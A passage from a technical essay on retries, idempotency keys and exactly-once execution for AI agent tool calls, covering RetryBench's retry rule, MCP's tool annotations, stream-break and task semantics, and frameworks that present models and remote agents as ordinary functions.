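Without a guaranteed limit on delays, a caller can still wait a while and hope that any delayed request has arrived. How much this helps depends on how long the delays are. In part of Li's work, the delays are log-uniform between 40 seconds and two hours, so a delay is as likely to fall between one and two minutes as between 30 minutes and an hour.

If the caller waits D seconds from sending the request, the share of delayed requests that will have taken effect is

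share covered = ln(D / 40) / ln(7,200 / 40) = ln(D / 40) / ln(180).

For a five-minute wait, D is 300, and the share is ln(7.5) / ln(180), or about 39%. The table compares the formula with the delays that Li's experiment drew, one for each of about 34 operations.

| Wait | Share covered by the formula | Share covered in Li's sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 8% | 12% |
| 5 minutes | 39% | 50% |
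| 15 minutes | 60% | 62% |
| 1 hour | 87% | 82% |

With so few delays, gaps of this size are unsurprising. Under the formula, each doubling of the wait covers another 13 percentage points of delayed requests, and covering 99% would take about an hour and 54 minutes. If the list of charges lags, the caller has to add that lag to each of these waits before reading the list.

These percentages are shares of late commits, not of all timeouts. If one timeout in ten involved a late commit, a caller that retried after an empty read-back at five minutes would charge the customer twice after about 6% of timeouts, compared with 10% if it retried within 40 seconds. But the caller would have to wait after nearly every timeout, including those where the request had been lost.

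Li assumed this distribution, so we can learn little about any real payment company from the exact figures. The distribution also has a maximum of two hours, so a caller that knew the limit could wait that long and then rely on the list. That would be tolerable for a monthly invoice but useless for a customer standing at a till. If every delay were 90 seconds and the caller knew it, waiting two minutes would be a good solution.

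### Repeating a request with the same key

Leach described a method of resending a request with the same idempotency key until an acknowledgement arrives. Li's second proposition is that this method gives exactly-once execution even when commits are late, with no need to wait. The service must execute the request for each key at most once and return the original outcome for repeats. If a failure interrupts a batch, such as a request to insert four database rows, the service must resume where it stopped.

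Every copy of the request carries the same key, so at most one copy can take effect. The caller keeps retrying until the service acknowledges the request, so at least one copy takes effect. In the earlier example, the retry at 21 seconds charges the customer, and the original at 90 seconds does nothing because the service has already executed a request with that key.

This also covers redelivery, in which the transport delivers one request twice. Redelivery may produce no error, so a caller that checks only after errors could miss it. The key has to be on the first request, because adding one only to the retry leaves the original in transit without it.

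The other conditions are hard to meet. A service that must execute the request for each key at most once has to do so even if it crashes. Helland describes the same difficulty for services that record which messages they have processed. If a service records a message and crashes before doing the work, it never does the work. If it does the work and crashes before recording the message, the message comes back and the service repeats the work. Doing the work and recording the message in a single database transaction avoids both problems, but Helland says this option is not commonly available.

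The caller also needs an acknowledgement eventually. If the service never comes back, repeating the request is still safe, but the customer may never be charged.

Retrying a request doesn't always reveal its outcome, as Stripe's *Advanced error handling* shows. Under version 1 of Stripe's interface, if a charge sent with a key ends in an internal server error, Stripe saves that error and returns it to every retry with the same key. These retries won't charge the customer twice, but the caller can't tell from them whether the charge went through. Stripe tells callers to look up the charge instead, and not to try a new key until they have resolved the first attempt.

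Stripe may delete a key after 24 hours, so it tells callers to stop retrying then, with either the old key or a new one, and to find out what happened another way, contacting its support staff if necessary. Version 2 of the interface extends the window to 30 days. Both windows are much longer than Li's two-hour delays.

### When a retry is justified

Liu, Liu and Lu (2026), in *RetryBench*, combined these ideas into a rule for judging a single retry. It allows a retry in two situations:

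- The retry carries a key that the service guarantees will prevent a second effect, for the same operation with the same arguments, while the service still remembers the key.
- In every situation consistent with what the caller has seen and what the service guarantees, the original attempt has ended, has had no effect and cannot have one later.

If what the caller sees contradicts the service's guarantees, the rule does not permit a retry on that basis. An empty read-back usually fails the second test, because the request may still be running or may have succeeded but not yet appeared in the list. The table shows the results of each choice after an empty read-back, for a task that must take effect exactly once.

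| Action | Does the rule allow a retry? | Original failed for good | Original still running | Original succeeded, but the read was out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry with the original key | Yes | 1 effect | 1 effect | 1 effect |
| Retry with a different key | No | 1 effect | 2 effects | 2 effects |
| Wait, or report the outcome as unresolved | Not a retry | 0 effects, task left open | 1 effect, task left open | 1 effect, task left open |
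| Stop and call the task complete | Not a retry | 0 effects | 1 effect | 1 effect |

Waiting doesn't help in RetryBench because it allows only one decision and provides no further observations. A retry without a key has the same results as one with a different key.

The rule is to judge a decision by what the caller could know, not by how things turned out. A retry with a different key produces the right result if the original happened to fail, but the caller couldn't have known that it had. Calling the task complete without evidence produces the right result more often, in two of the three cases in the table. A test that checked only the final state would reward both choices.

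The rule is too strict for some purposes because it leaves out how likely each case is and how much harm a mistake would do. If an agent is paging the on-call engineer about a serious outage, a second page is a minor nuisance but a missing one could be a disaster, so retrying would be sensible even though the rule forbids it. The rule seems about right for charging a customer's card.

### A caller that writes its request again

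An idempotency key works only if the caller can send the same request again. An ordinary program does this easily, because its retry runs the same code with the same variables. A model that receives a timeout error writes a new tool call. *Exactly-Once Was Hard Before Your Agent Could Retry Itself* (2026), an engineering blog post on tianpan.co, describes how the new call may reword an argument, round a number differently or add a field that the first call left out. If the harness computes the key from the text of the request, the retry gets a different key and the service executes it as a new action.

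Even an unchanged request can look different when an agent repeats it. In one of Li's recorded runs, an agent listed the recent posts on a social platform before and after a retry, with the same two arguments in the opposite order. The order made no difference because the call only read data. Sorting the arguments before computing a key would give both calls the same key, but it wouldn't do that for an email the agent had reworded.

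Mansoor and colleagues compute their key from the agent's identity, the type of action, its arguments and the time, rounded to some interval. Retries inside their wrapper reuse the key, so they are safe if the service honours it. If the model later issues the call again with a changed argument or in a new time interval, the key changes and the service treats the call as a new request. Conversely, if a customer intentionally places two identical 50-dollar orders within one interval, both get the same key and the shop is paid only once.

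*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) computes the key only from fields the tool's developer selects. A key for a support ticket might use the customer and the order number but leave out the description, which the model is likely to reword. The developer has to include enough fields to distinguish a new action from a retry, but leave out those that could change on a retry and make it look like a new action.

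It is safer not to derive the key from the model's wording. Stripe suggests using something that already exists, such as a shopping cart's identifier. The harness should also keep the original arguments, because Stripe rejects a request that reuses a key with different arguments. This prevents a second charge, but a model could easily take it to mean that the first charge failed. Stripe says that before sending a corrected request with a new key, the caller must establish that the original did not succeed and is not still running, which is essentially RetryBench's second condition.

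Leaving the model to carry the key from one call to the next is risky. In Li's experiments, one agent made a new key for its retry by adding "-retry1" to the old one, which defeated the key's purpose. *ContractBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could use links, tokens and similar data exactly as a tool had returned them and before they expired. The best of 38 models succeeded in 77.8% of attempts, and none could reproduce a web address of 8,192 bytes from earlier in a conversation. These results don't measure how often models miscopy keys, because many of the failures involved missed deadlines, newer models have since replaced those tested, and a key of 30 characters is far easier to copy than that address. Still, a harness can store a key without any risk of rewording it, so there is little reason to give the job to the model.

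The problem grows when one agent delegates work to another. Guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, calls a stable key "the single most important detail to get right" and recommends passing the parent task's key, or one computed from it, to the agents that do the work. If the outer agent's request for a flight times out and it asks the travel-booking agent again, both requests then lead to the same key and only one booking. This depends on the travel-booking agent dividing up the task the same way each time. If it books a return ticket on the first run and two single tickets on the second, keys computed for each booking may not match.

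Saltzer and colleagues described a version of this problem in which a human user gets no response from a remote system, is puzzled, and starts a new login, which the network cannot recognise as a repeat. A model that writes a second "charge_customer" call is in much the same position. The harness can store the key for the first charge, but, like the queue in Waldo and colleagues' story, it cannot distinguish a retry from a new order by the call's contents alone. A component that can distinguish them, such as the model or the shop's order system, has to identify the order before the first attempt.

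## What the Model Context Protocol tells the caller

Once some component has identified an order, the harness still has to send the identifier to the service. For many tools, it now does this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared format for listing and calling tools. Anthropic released MCP as an open-source project in November 2024, and by July 2026 developers were downloading its main software libraries almost half a billion times a month, according to Model Context Protocol's release post (2026). In MCP, a server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the part of the harness that connects to it. Their messages follow JSON-RPC, a convention for remote procedure calls (RPCs) written in JSON, so an MCP tool call is an RPC.

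The people who write MCP servers and the people who write clients often work for different companies and never speak to each other, so they can rely only on the information the specification provides for. This makes the specification good evidence of what a widely used tool interface shows and hides.

### The same form for local and remote tools

MCP has two standard ways of carrying messages, called transports. With stdio, the client starts the server as a process on its own machine and exchanges lines of text with it. With Streamable HTTP, the client sends each message to a web address. MCP's page on transports states that "protocol semantics are identical on every transport". *Make MCP Stateless* (SEP-2575), the proposal behind much of the current version, calls the transport "an implementation detail only". The maintainers treat transports this way so that developers can switch a tool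 from one to the other without much rewriting.

In Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a tool definition has a name, a description and a schema for the arguments. It can also have a display title, icons, a schema for the results and annotations about the tool's behaviour. The definition has no field for where the tool runs. The example definitions for "calculate_sum", which adds two numbers, and "get_weather" have the same form.

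The model gets the same kind of description for a stdio server as for a distant web server, although only the stdio server falls within the middle ground that Waldo and colleagues accepted for programs on one machine. Adding a field marked "local" would not help much. A stdio server for "charge_customer" runs on the shop's own machine but contacts the payment company over the internet, so the client cannot watch the risky step. A field showing whether the call is safe to repeat would be more useful.

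### Four hints

Since March 2025, Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers have been able to attach four yes-or-no annotations to each tool. The maintainers reviewed these annotations in a March 2026 post on the MCP blog.

| Annotation | What it means if true | Default | What a client might do if it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False | Skip the confirmation prompt |
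| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy something, not only add | True | Warn the user first |
| idempotentHint | A repeat with the same arguments is safe | False | Retry after a failure |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside entities | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

Of these, openWorldHint comes closest to stating a location, but "outside" can mean beyond the machine or beyond a company's network, depending on where the server runs. The hint's main use is to warn of content that an attacker may have planted, such as instructions hidden in a calendar event.

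The defaults are deliberately pessimistic. If "charge_customer" has no annotations, a client should assume that it changes things, perhaps destructively, and that repeating it is unsafe. A client that follows these defaults would not retry the charge automatically. But the maintainers report that many servers ship without annotations and that clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults. MCP's own example server, Everything, did not declare all four hints on all 18 of its tools until May 2026, when the project accepted a change by olaservo (2026). The blog post encourages server developers to set three of the hints where they apply but leaves out idempotentHint, which matters most after a timeout.

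Clients must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A malicious server can declare a tool read-only and then use it to delete the user's files. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers altogether. The resulting specification calls every annotation a hint and lets each client decide how much weight to give it.

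A server can also give a client a wrong hint by mistake. Suppose a developer marks the "charge_customer" tool as idempotent because the payment company accepts idempotency keys, but the tool's code generates a new key for every call. A client that relies on the hint and retries after a timeout can charge the customer twice.

The maintainers distinguish hints from contracts: "Hints inform decisions; contracts enforce them." They argue that an annotation that is useful only when true is a contract and belongs in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime. By that test, idempotentHint seems to be in the wrong place, because a false statement that a charge is safe to repeat can cost a customer money, whereas a false display title does little harm.

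Even a true hint covers only a small part of a tool contract in Li's sense. The four annotations can't specify whether the service accepts a key, how long it stores one, which other tool could confirm the effect, or how soon the effect becomes visible. The destructiveHint annotation doesn't help with duplicates either, because creating a second support ticket only adds something. A client that asks for confirmation only before destructive calls would allow the second ticket without asking.

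### Whether the model sees the hints

Neither the blog post nor the specification's page on tools establishes whether clients pass the hints to the model. The post describes only uses by the client or its user, such as confirmation prompts and rules that block certain tools. According to the maintainers, no client yet displays annotations as context in its approval prompts, so even the person approving a call may not see them.

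The tool formats that OpenAI and Anthropic document for their models centre on a name, a description and a schema, so a client would probably have to write a hint into the description for the model to see it. Elsewhere, the specification advises a server whose shopping baskets expire after 24 hours to include this in the tool's description "so the model can see it". Clients may well differ in whether they pass hints to the model, so a server developer who needs the model to know that a call is unsafe to repeat should write that in the description too.

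### When a response stream breaks

The version of MCP dated 28 July 2026 removed a client's ability to recover missed messages after a connection fails. Over Streamable HTTP, a server can answer a tool call with a stream that carries progress messages and then the result. Earlier versions let a server number these messages so that a client could reconnect and collect what it had missed. Under the new version, according to the changelog, "A broken response stream loses the in-flight request", and clients "MUST re-issue it as a new request with a new request ID".

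Read literally, this requires the client to repeat every interrupted call. A milder reading is that a client that still wants the answer must send a new request, because it can no longer reconnect. Neither reading makes an exception for tools that are unsafe to repeat, and neither *Make MCP Stateless* nor the specification's pages on tools and cancellation contain one. The closest thing to a limit is a rule in *Make MCP Stateless* that work needing durability must use tasks, a separate feature for long-running calls.

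An MCP server also cannot guard against repeats by checking request IDs, as a Sun RPC server could by checking transaction numbers, because each repeat has a new ID.

Under Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), the server must now also treat a closed stream as a request to cancel, even if the network failed and the client still wanted the result. The server should stop work as soon as practical and must not send anything more about that request. *Streamable HTTP* calls the disconnection "unambiguous" because each request has its own stream. The disconnection does identify the request, but the client still can't tell from it whether the work was done. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) lets a server ignore a cancellation if it has already finished or cannot stop.

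Under the Model Context Protocol, a client that has waited too long for a reply should cancel the request and stop waiting. Over stdio the connection stays open, so a late reply can still arrive, and the client should ignore it. Ignoring it keeps clients simple, but that reply may be the only evidence the client ever gets that, for example, a charge went through.

### Two tickets for one printer

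Suppose an office assistant calls a tool named "create_ticket" to report a broken printer. The MCP server runs as several identical copies, and a load balancer sends each request to whichever copy is free.

| Step | Client | Server | Tickets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sends "create_ticket" as request 41 | The first copy opens a response stream | 0 |
| 2 | Waits | Creates ticket 1001 | 1 |
| 3 | Sees the stream break before a result arrives | Treats the break as a cancellation, but has nothing left to stop | 1 |
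| 4 | Sends the same call again as request 42 | A second copy receives what looks like a new request | 1 |
| 5 | Receives "Created ticket 1002" | Reports success | 2 |

Both programs followed the rules. If the client's library resent the request automatically, the model receives one success message, which gives no sign that ticket 1001 exists.

Under the earlier rules, a client could have reconnected at step 4 and collected the result for ticket 1001, if the server supported this and had kept the result. The new cancellation rule helps when the stream breaks before step 2 and the server detects the break in time. The server then stops processing the first request, and the second request creates the only ticket. But the server can't report to the client that it stopped, so the client can't determine whether a second request would create a duplicate ticket.

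The client might instead report the failure to the model. The specification defines two categories of error, both for cases where the server sent a reply. Clients may pass on protocol errors, such as an unknown tool name, and should pass on tool execution errors, which include invalid arguments and failures of an outside service. A broken stream is in neither category, so what the model sees after one depends on the client.

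The second hop can also fail. If the MCP server times out while waiting for the ticket system, it would normally return a tool execution error. *Tools* describes such errors as feedback that models can use to "self-correct and retry with adjusted parameters". That is sensible for a date in the wrong format, but after a lost acknowledgement it could repeat a call that had already succeeded, and the adjusted arguments would defeat any key that the harness computes from them. The result has a flag for errors but no standard value for "outcome unknown". The project's interest group on annotations lists annotations on tool responses among its open questions, and marking unknown outcomes would be a natural use for them.

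### Handles that the model carries

The July version also exposed state that earlier versions had hidden. Previously, a server could keep a shopping basket in the session, its memory of one client's connection, so the model could call "add_item" twice and then "checkout" without naming the basket. The proposal to remove sessions uses this as its main example. Now a tool such as "create_basket" returns a handle like "bsk_a1b2c3", and the model includes it in each later call. The maintainers say this works better than hidden session state because the model can see the handle and pass it between tools.

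A handle can also prevent duplicates. If the server marks the basket as paid, it can refuse a second "checkout" with the same handle, much as Stripe suggests using a shopping cart's identifier as an idempotency key. The handle doesn't help with "add_item", because a second identical call could be a retry or a customer's request for another of the same item.

The maintainers' advice on expired handles can lead to duplicate purchases. They recommend that the server return an error saying the handle is expired or unknown, so that the model can create a new one. Suppose the server deletes each basket after a successful checkout, and the network loses the reply. The model tries again, gets an error saying the basket is unknown, builds a new one and buys everything a second time. Keeping paid baskets on file for a while would prevent this.

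### Tasks and the lost handle

Before the Model Context Protocol added tasks, a client had no standard way to check whether a call was still running. In *Tasks*, Bansal and Chang (2025) describe teams at Amazon that split long jobs into one tool that started the work and another that fetched the result, so the model had to keep checking whether the job was done. One team found that the model made up job names. In another case, the model checked once, wrote that it was "waiting", and ended its turn.

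*Tasks Extension* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026) sets out the current design, in which the server can answer a tool call with a task handle instead of a result. The client then asks for the task's status, which is working, waiting for input, completed, cancelled or failed. The server must not return the handle until such a query would succeed. Once the client has the handle, a broken connection does little harm, because the client can repeat the query without changing anything. The status also shows whether work is still running or has failed, which an ordinary read-back cannot show.

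If the network loses the reply that carries the handle, the task exists but the client doesn't know its identifier. Bansal and Chang had foreseen this and had the client choose the identifier before sending the request. A client that got no reply could then send the same identifier again, and the server would recognise it. They warned that if the server made the identifiers, the client would have "no safe way to retry", because retrying could create a duplicate. Their rules allowed servers to check for repeated identifiers but did not require it, so the protection was incomplete.

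In the November 2025 version of the specification, the receiver of the request generated the identifier, and in the current design the server still does. Chang and McCaffrey also removed the command for listing tasks, because without sessions a server often cannot tell which tasks belong to which caller. This is a reasonable security decision, but it means a client that has lost a handle cannot look for it, and may start the work twice if it repeats the call.

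A client cannot insist on a task for a risky call either, because the server decides case by case. Client libraries may also do all the status checks themselves and pass on only the final result, so a task that took three hours can look to the model like any other function call. Support for tasks has been slow to arrive. In *MCP Tasks (async)*, a talk on why agents had not adopted tasks, Davis (2026) thought that client developers had good reasons to wait, because the protocol was complicated and the November version was experimental. Davis works for Temporal, which sells software for long-running work.

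### No standard place for a key

A field for an idempotency key would fix the ticket example if the server honoured the key. In March 2026, a draft change to MCP's Python library added a key to every tool call (MarlzRana, 2026, *wip*, pull request 2338). Developers could set the number of retries, which defaulted to zero, and the library would resend the call with the same key after each timeout. The draft came out of discussions in MCP's financial services group and was meant as a demonstration.

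A maintainer closed it the same day because the library cannot include fields that the specification lacks. The maintainer explained that the project had postponed idempotency keys during its work on tasks and left them to the transports group, but nobody had yet filed a proposal. The changelog for the July version, four months later, lists no such field. Unfortunately, clients were told to resend interrupted calls before they had a standard way to do so safely.

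Servers can still accept a key as an ordinary argument, but then the model has to include it in the call. A company that controls both the client and the server could put the key in each request's metadata instead, but an off-the-shelf client would not send it.

The US National Security Agency noticed the gap before the July version came out. Its *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), published in May, states that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP" and that implementers may handle it badly or overlook it. The remark is a brief example in a passage about access tokens and stolen sessions, where the agency is mainly concerned with an attacker who captures a message and resends it.

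The agency recommends expiry times, signatures and replay protection for messages, partly to prevent "unintended re-execution errors". These measures can stop an exact copy of an old message. They would not necessarily stop request 42 in the ticket example, because it is a new message from a legitimate client, with a new identifier and, if the client signs its messages, a valid new signature. An idempotency key shared with the original request would let the server recognise the repeat.

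### Forty years of RPC

The best-known complaint that MCP ignores the history of RPC is Julien Simon's *Why MCP's Disregard for 40 Years of RPC Best Practices Will Burn Enterprises*. It examined the June 2025 version and argued that MCP had traded robustness for easy adoption. Simon listed many features of older systems that MCP lacked, and the July 2026 version added several of them.

| Simon's complaint | Position in the July 2026 version |
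|---|---|
| Sessions tie a client to one server | No sessions, so any copy of a server can take any request |
| No cache controls | Lists of tools and some other results carry a time limit for reuse |
| No way to trace a request across services | Documented conventions for passing trace identifiers |
| Tool errors don't separate temporary from permanent failures | Still one error flag, with details left to the server |
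| No standard semantics for safe retries | Still only idempotentHint, with no key |

Simon slightly overstated the case on safe retries, because idempotentHint already existed in the version under review. But the complaint largely holds, because the hint is untrusted and describes a tool, so it doesn't guarantee that a particular request is safe to retry.

Older systems had a worse record than Simon's title implies. Sun's RPC left duplicate detection optional, and CORBA, which Simon praises for its consistent interfaces, was among the systems that Waldo and colleagues criticised. MCP's designers could have learned from RPC's problems with retries, but there was no agreed practice for them to copy. Simon's trading and medical disasters are also hypothetical, so the essay shows what the protocol lacked but not how often this caused harm.

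The maintainers argue for simplicity in *Make MCP Stateless*, which is not a reply to Simon. When a server has to remember each client, operators must keep sending that client to the same machine, and the session is lost if the machine fails. Client and server developers have to write code for reconnecting and for clearing out old sessions, a common source of bugs. The maintainers rejected an optional session mode because everyone would have had to build and test two versions of everything. They call their approach "pay as you go", with simple requests by default and extra machinery only for work that needs it.

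This is a strong argument for tools that only read data. If any copy of the server can answer any request, repeating a failed weather lookup does almost no harm. The Agentic AI Foundation, in an article on the transport group's plans, described the benefit of self-contained requests as "You don't lose work." But repeating a "create_ticket" call could create a second ticket.

An optional field for idempotency keys would fit the maintainers' "pay as you go" principle rather well. Somebody has to record which keys have already been used, but MCP servers could still run without shared storage, which was the aim of the July version. The payment company behind "charge_customer" already keeps such a record, so any copy of the MCP server would only have to forward the key. A ticket system without such a record would have to add one to its own database, but only for the tools that create something.

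## Models and remote agents presented as ordinary functions

MCP at least makes it explicit that the client is calling a tool. Some libraries hide even that, so a program can call a language model, or an agent on another server, as it would call a function that adds two numbers. Developers can do this by having a model carry out a function in an ordinary program, wrapping a remote agent so that it looks local, or letting the model write a program in which remote tools appear as library functions.

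### A function without a body

Suppose the shop receives two similar orders and its program has to decide whether a customer has sent one order twice. This takes some judgement, so the programmer gives the job to a model. In Jac, a language that extends Python, the definition takes one line:

```
def is_duplicate(first: Order, second: Order) -> bool by llm();
```

The rest of the program calls `is_duplicate(a, b)` and gets back true or false. The words "by llm" appear only in the definition, so a programmer cannot tell from the call that a model is involved.

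Mars, Sivasothynathan and colleagues (2024), in *Meaning-Typed Programming*, introduced this design in order to hide the work of using a model. Normally a programmer has to write a prompt, send it and extract the answer from whatever text comes back. One of their examples needs 41 lines of code for this, compared with 6 in their own system, which works as follows:

1. The compiler records the names, types and comments that give the function its meaning.
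2. When the program calls the function, the runtime (the software that supports the running program) adds the current values and builds a prompt.
3. The model replies in text, and the runtime tries to convert the reply to the declared type.
4. If the conversion fails, the runtime sends the model a short correction and tries again.

Mars and colleagues asked 20 software developers to complete three tasks with this system and two others, allowing 90 minutes per task. Their system had the highest success rate on two of the tasks, and the developers generally preferred it. But success meant writing a program that gave accurate outputs for the test inputs, so the study measured how easily people can get a program working. It doesn't address the old complaint about RPC because it didn't measure what developers do when a call fails.

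Despite the one-line definition, the current library raises seven kinds of exception, according to Jaseci's *byLLM Reference*. They cover problems such as a rejected access key or a reply that won't convert to the declared type, but none is specifically for a timeout. Jaseci added these explicit types in version 0.5.4, partly to help with retries.

Automatic repeats are harder to see. If a function must return anything other than plain text and the reply is empty or unreadable, the library queries the model again up to three times. The caller receives only the final result or an exception, and may pay for four replies. A developer can also replace the model with a pool of models without changing any calls. With three models in the pool, one retry each and the default limit of 60 seconds per request, a single call to `is_duplicate` could take six minutes to fail.

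A function like this can have tools of its own, and a programmer can easily hide information about them from the model by accident. Suppose the docstring of "charge_customer" (the comment that describes the function to its readers) includes the warning "never call this twice for one order". The model would receive this warning with OpenAI's library, which copies docstrings into tool descriptions, but not with byLLM, which uses only descriptions that the programmer marks with a special keyword.

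### Remote agents used like local ones

LangChain's *How to interact with a deployment using RemoteGraph* describes a wrapper for agents built with LangGraph, the company's library for agents made of connected steps. A program calls an agent on another server like this:

```
result = booking_agent.invoke(request)
```

Developers call a remote agent through LangChain's wrapper the same way they call an agent inside the program. LangChain suggests building and testing an agent locally, then using the wrapper in production, which is close to the plan that Waldo and colleagues rejected. It also warns against using the wrapper to call an agent on the same deployment as the caller, because the calls can deadlock, each side waiting for the other. So developers still need to know where an agent runs, even though the call doesn't show it.

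If the remote agent hits an error, the program gets a RemoteException. According to LangChain, the call starts a run on the server and waits for it to finish. As with other remote calls, a timeout therefore leaves it unclear whether the agent has acted, for example by booking a flight.

Google's *Quickstart* for its Agent Development Kit gives an outer agent two helpers. One rolls dice in the same program, and the other runs on a separate server and checks whether numbers are prime. The developer lists them together:

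```
sub_agents=[roll_agent, prime_agent]
```

The web address appears only in the definition of `prime_agent`. Nothing in the helper's description or the outer agent's instructions indicates that the helper is remote. Google labels the feature experimental and lets developers add a function that inspects each reply. If that function returns nothing, the library drops the reply. If a developer filtered out a booking agent's confirmation this way, the outer agent would be unable to tell whether the booking had succeeded, just as if the network had lost the acknowledgement.

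OpenAI turns an agent into a tool with one method:

```
booking_agent.as_tool(tool_name="book_flight", tool_description="Book a flight")
```

The developer can limit how many turns the inner agent takes, but a turn has no fixed length, so this is a poor substitute for a time limit. OpenAI tells developers to write their own function around the inner agent if they want retries that depend on what went wrong. The developer can also choose which part of the inner agent's output to return. OpenAI's sample code looks for a piece of JSON and, if it finds none, returns an empty JSON object. The outer agent then gets a valid but empty result, when an error would have been more useful.

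### Programs that the model writes

Anthropic and the web infrastructure company Cloudflare both recommend a different arrangement for agents with many tools. The harness turns each MCP tool into a function, the model writes a program that calls these functions, and the program runs in an isolated environment called a sandbox. *Code Mode*, in which Varda and Pai introduced Cloudflare's version, describes an MCP tool as "essentially a remote procedure call (RPC) function". Like the old RPC programmer, the model writes the code around each call and decides in advance how that code will handle errors.

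Cloudflare's *Codemode* includes a sample program of the kind a model might write. With shorter names, it looks like this:

```
const w = await codemode.getWeather({ location: "London" });
if (w.includes("sunny")) {
  await codemode.sendEmail(note);
}
return { w, notified: true };
```

The word `await` shows that a result may take time to arrive. It appears before both calls, so it doesn't distinguish the first, which is harmless to repeat, from the second, which sends another email if repeated.

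The sample also mistakenly returns `notified: true` whatever the weather. On a cloudy day, the program would send nothing, no call would fail and no error would appear, but the model would read that the program had notified the team.

By default, Cloudflare stops a program after 30 seconds. If the model writes a loop that charges 40 customers, and each charge takes a second, about 30 customers will have paid when time runs out. If the program logged each charge and the log survives, the model can carry on from the right place. Otherwise it has to check every customer's charges or risk charging many of them again. Cook and colleagues' blocks of remote operations had a similar weakness because more work depended on each reply, although there were fewer replies to lose. As a safeguard, Cloudflare leaves any tool that needs a person's approval out of the generated code, so a developer can keep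 "charge_customer" out of such loops by requiring approval for it.

The table compares the limits and signs of failure in these designs.

| Design | Time limit | How a failure appears |
|---|---|---|
| byLLM function | 60 seconds per request when the developer uses a pool | An exception in the program |
| LangChain's remote agent | The client's default, unless the developer changes it | An exception in the program |
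| OpenAI's agent as a tool | A limit on turns, not on time | By default, text that the outer model reads |
| Cloudflare's generated program | 30 seconds for the whole program | An error message, with any logged output |

Google also lists optional timeout and retry settings for its remote agents. Google's *Class RemoteA2AAgent*, which documents an earlier Java version, includes an exception for errors in the client. A timeout, retry or exception doesn't show whether the remote agent did the work.

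Costs are easier to measure. Companies charge for models by the token, a short piece of text, and an agent with many tools can use most of its tokens reading tool definitions. In Anthropic's example, a program that loads only the definitions it needs reduces the total from 150,000 tokens to 2,000. AIMultiple, an industry research firm, found that code execution used about 175,000 tokens in total, compared with about 775,000 for ordinary tool calls, even though the model wrote 2.2 times as much output because it had to produce the code. The saving depends on how many tools an agent has and how large their results are.

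### Seconds instead of microseconds

A model is slow wherever it runs. According to Jaseci, one model call in an agent that looks up the weather typically takes one to two seconds. An empty remote call on Birrell and Nelson's machines in 1984 took about 1.1 milliseconds, so a model call today takes roughly a thousand times as long. Most of that time is not due to distance.

Running the model on the caller's own machine avoids the network, but calls can still be slow. Mars and colleagues ran some models on a local server and set a 120-second limit for a school mathematics question. With the newest of these models, the rival system DSPy lost accuracy mostly because it exceeded the limit. In byLLM, the first call to a local model can also start a download of about five gigabytes, which is unusual for a function call. The library asks the user for confirmation first and refuses the download if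 nobody is there to answer.

An ordinary program can read the clock before and after a call. A model receives only the text in its conversation, which doesn't show that ten minutes have passed unless the harness includes the time. Jaseci's example of extra information for a model includes the current time, which the programmer has to pass in. The library also measures how long each call takes, but sends the result to the developer's monitoring code after the call ends. A developer can add a function that stops an agent between steps, but the function receives the number of steps and tokens so far, not the elapsed time.

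Some evidence suggests that models handle time badly. Many of the failures in ContractBench involved missed deadlines, although the test did not separately measure how well models judge elapsed time. The behavior of the model that told Bansal and Chang's colleagues it was "waiting" and then ended its turn is consistent with this, but it is only one case.

Letting code do the waiting is safer. Anthropic suggests that an agent waiting for a deployment should write a loop that checks for the notification, rather than alternate between tool calls and pauses. The computer's clock then measures the delay. This works for short waits, but Cloudflare's 30-second limit would end the loop long before the two-hour delays in Li's experiment were over.

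### Copies of a conversation

Agents have a version of RPC's pointer problem. One agent can't read another's context, meaning everything in the model's conversation, so the software must copy whatever the other agent needs. Google's *Class RemoteA2AAgent* converts a session's history into messages for the remote agent. By default, OpenAI's inner agents receive a single piece of text that the outer model writes. LangChain's remote agents keep nothing after a run unless the developer supplies an identifier for the conversation.

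Suppose a customer tells the outer agent, "The airline's site froze when I paid, so check whether I already have a seat before you book." The outer agent passes on only "Book a flight to Paris". The inner agent has no reason to check for an earlier booking, so the customer may end up with two seats. Lupine could catch a misused pointer, but no type check can detect that the customer's instruction was left out, and the inner agent will probably proceed as if the request were complete.

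Long conversations lose information even without a second agent. When a conversation fills 80% of the model's context window, byLLM has a model summarise the older tool calls and replaces them with the summary. It keeps the original task and the three most recent rounds of calls word for word. Summarising lets an agent work for much longer, but the summary might include "charged the customer" and omit the idempotency key or the fact that the charge had timed out. If the agent later has to determine whether the customer paid, the original calls are no longer in its context. A developer can write a custom summariser that always keeps such details, or the harness can store them outside the conversation, as it should with idempotency keys in any case.

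Generated programs avoid some of this copying. When a model moves a meeting transcript from one service to another through ordinary tool calls, it reads the text and writes it out again. Anthropic estimates that this could add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting, and warns that models may make mistakes when copying large documents. A program can hold the transcript in a variable and pass it on unchanged. It can do the same with an idempotency key, as long as it saves the key to a file before it stops, because the next program the model writes starts with new variables.

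The drawback is that the model receives only what the program prints. In another of Anthropic's examples, it receives five rows of a 10,000-row spreadsheet. That is sensible for a summary of sales, but if the program charges customers and prints only the first five results, the model won't receive any sign of a timeout on the sixth charge.

### Different answers and wrong answers

Calling `is_duplicate` changes nothing outside the program, so repeating it is safe in the sense that mattered for RPC. But the two calls may return different answers. Suppose the first call returns "true", the network loses the reply, and the retry returns "false". The shop now treats the orders as separate and charges for both. Unlike a Stripe request repeated with its key, a repeated model call produces a new result. If later steps must agree with the first answer the program accepts, the program has to save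 that answer. Runtimes that replay a program after a crash also rely on saved results.

Developers can reduce the variation by lowering a setting called temperature, and Jaseci describes a value of zero as deterministic. This doesn't help if the repeated call goes to a different model. A byLLM pool can choose a model at random for each call or move to the next one after a failure. Even without a pool, if the developer hasn't chosen a model, the library uses one of OpenAI's when the machine has an access key and can fall back to a much smaller local model when it doesn't. Moving an RPC procedure to another machine changes how long it takes and how it can fail, but the procedure remains the same code, whereas running a byLLM program on another machine can change which model answers.

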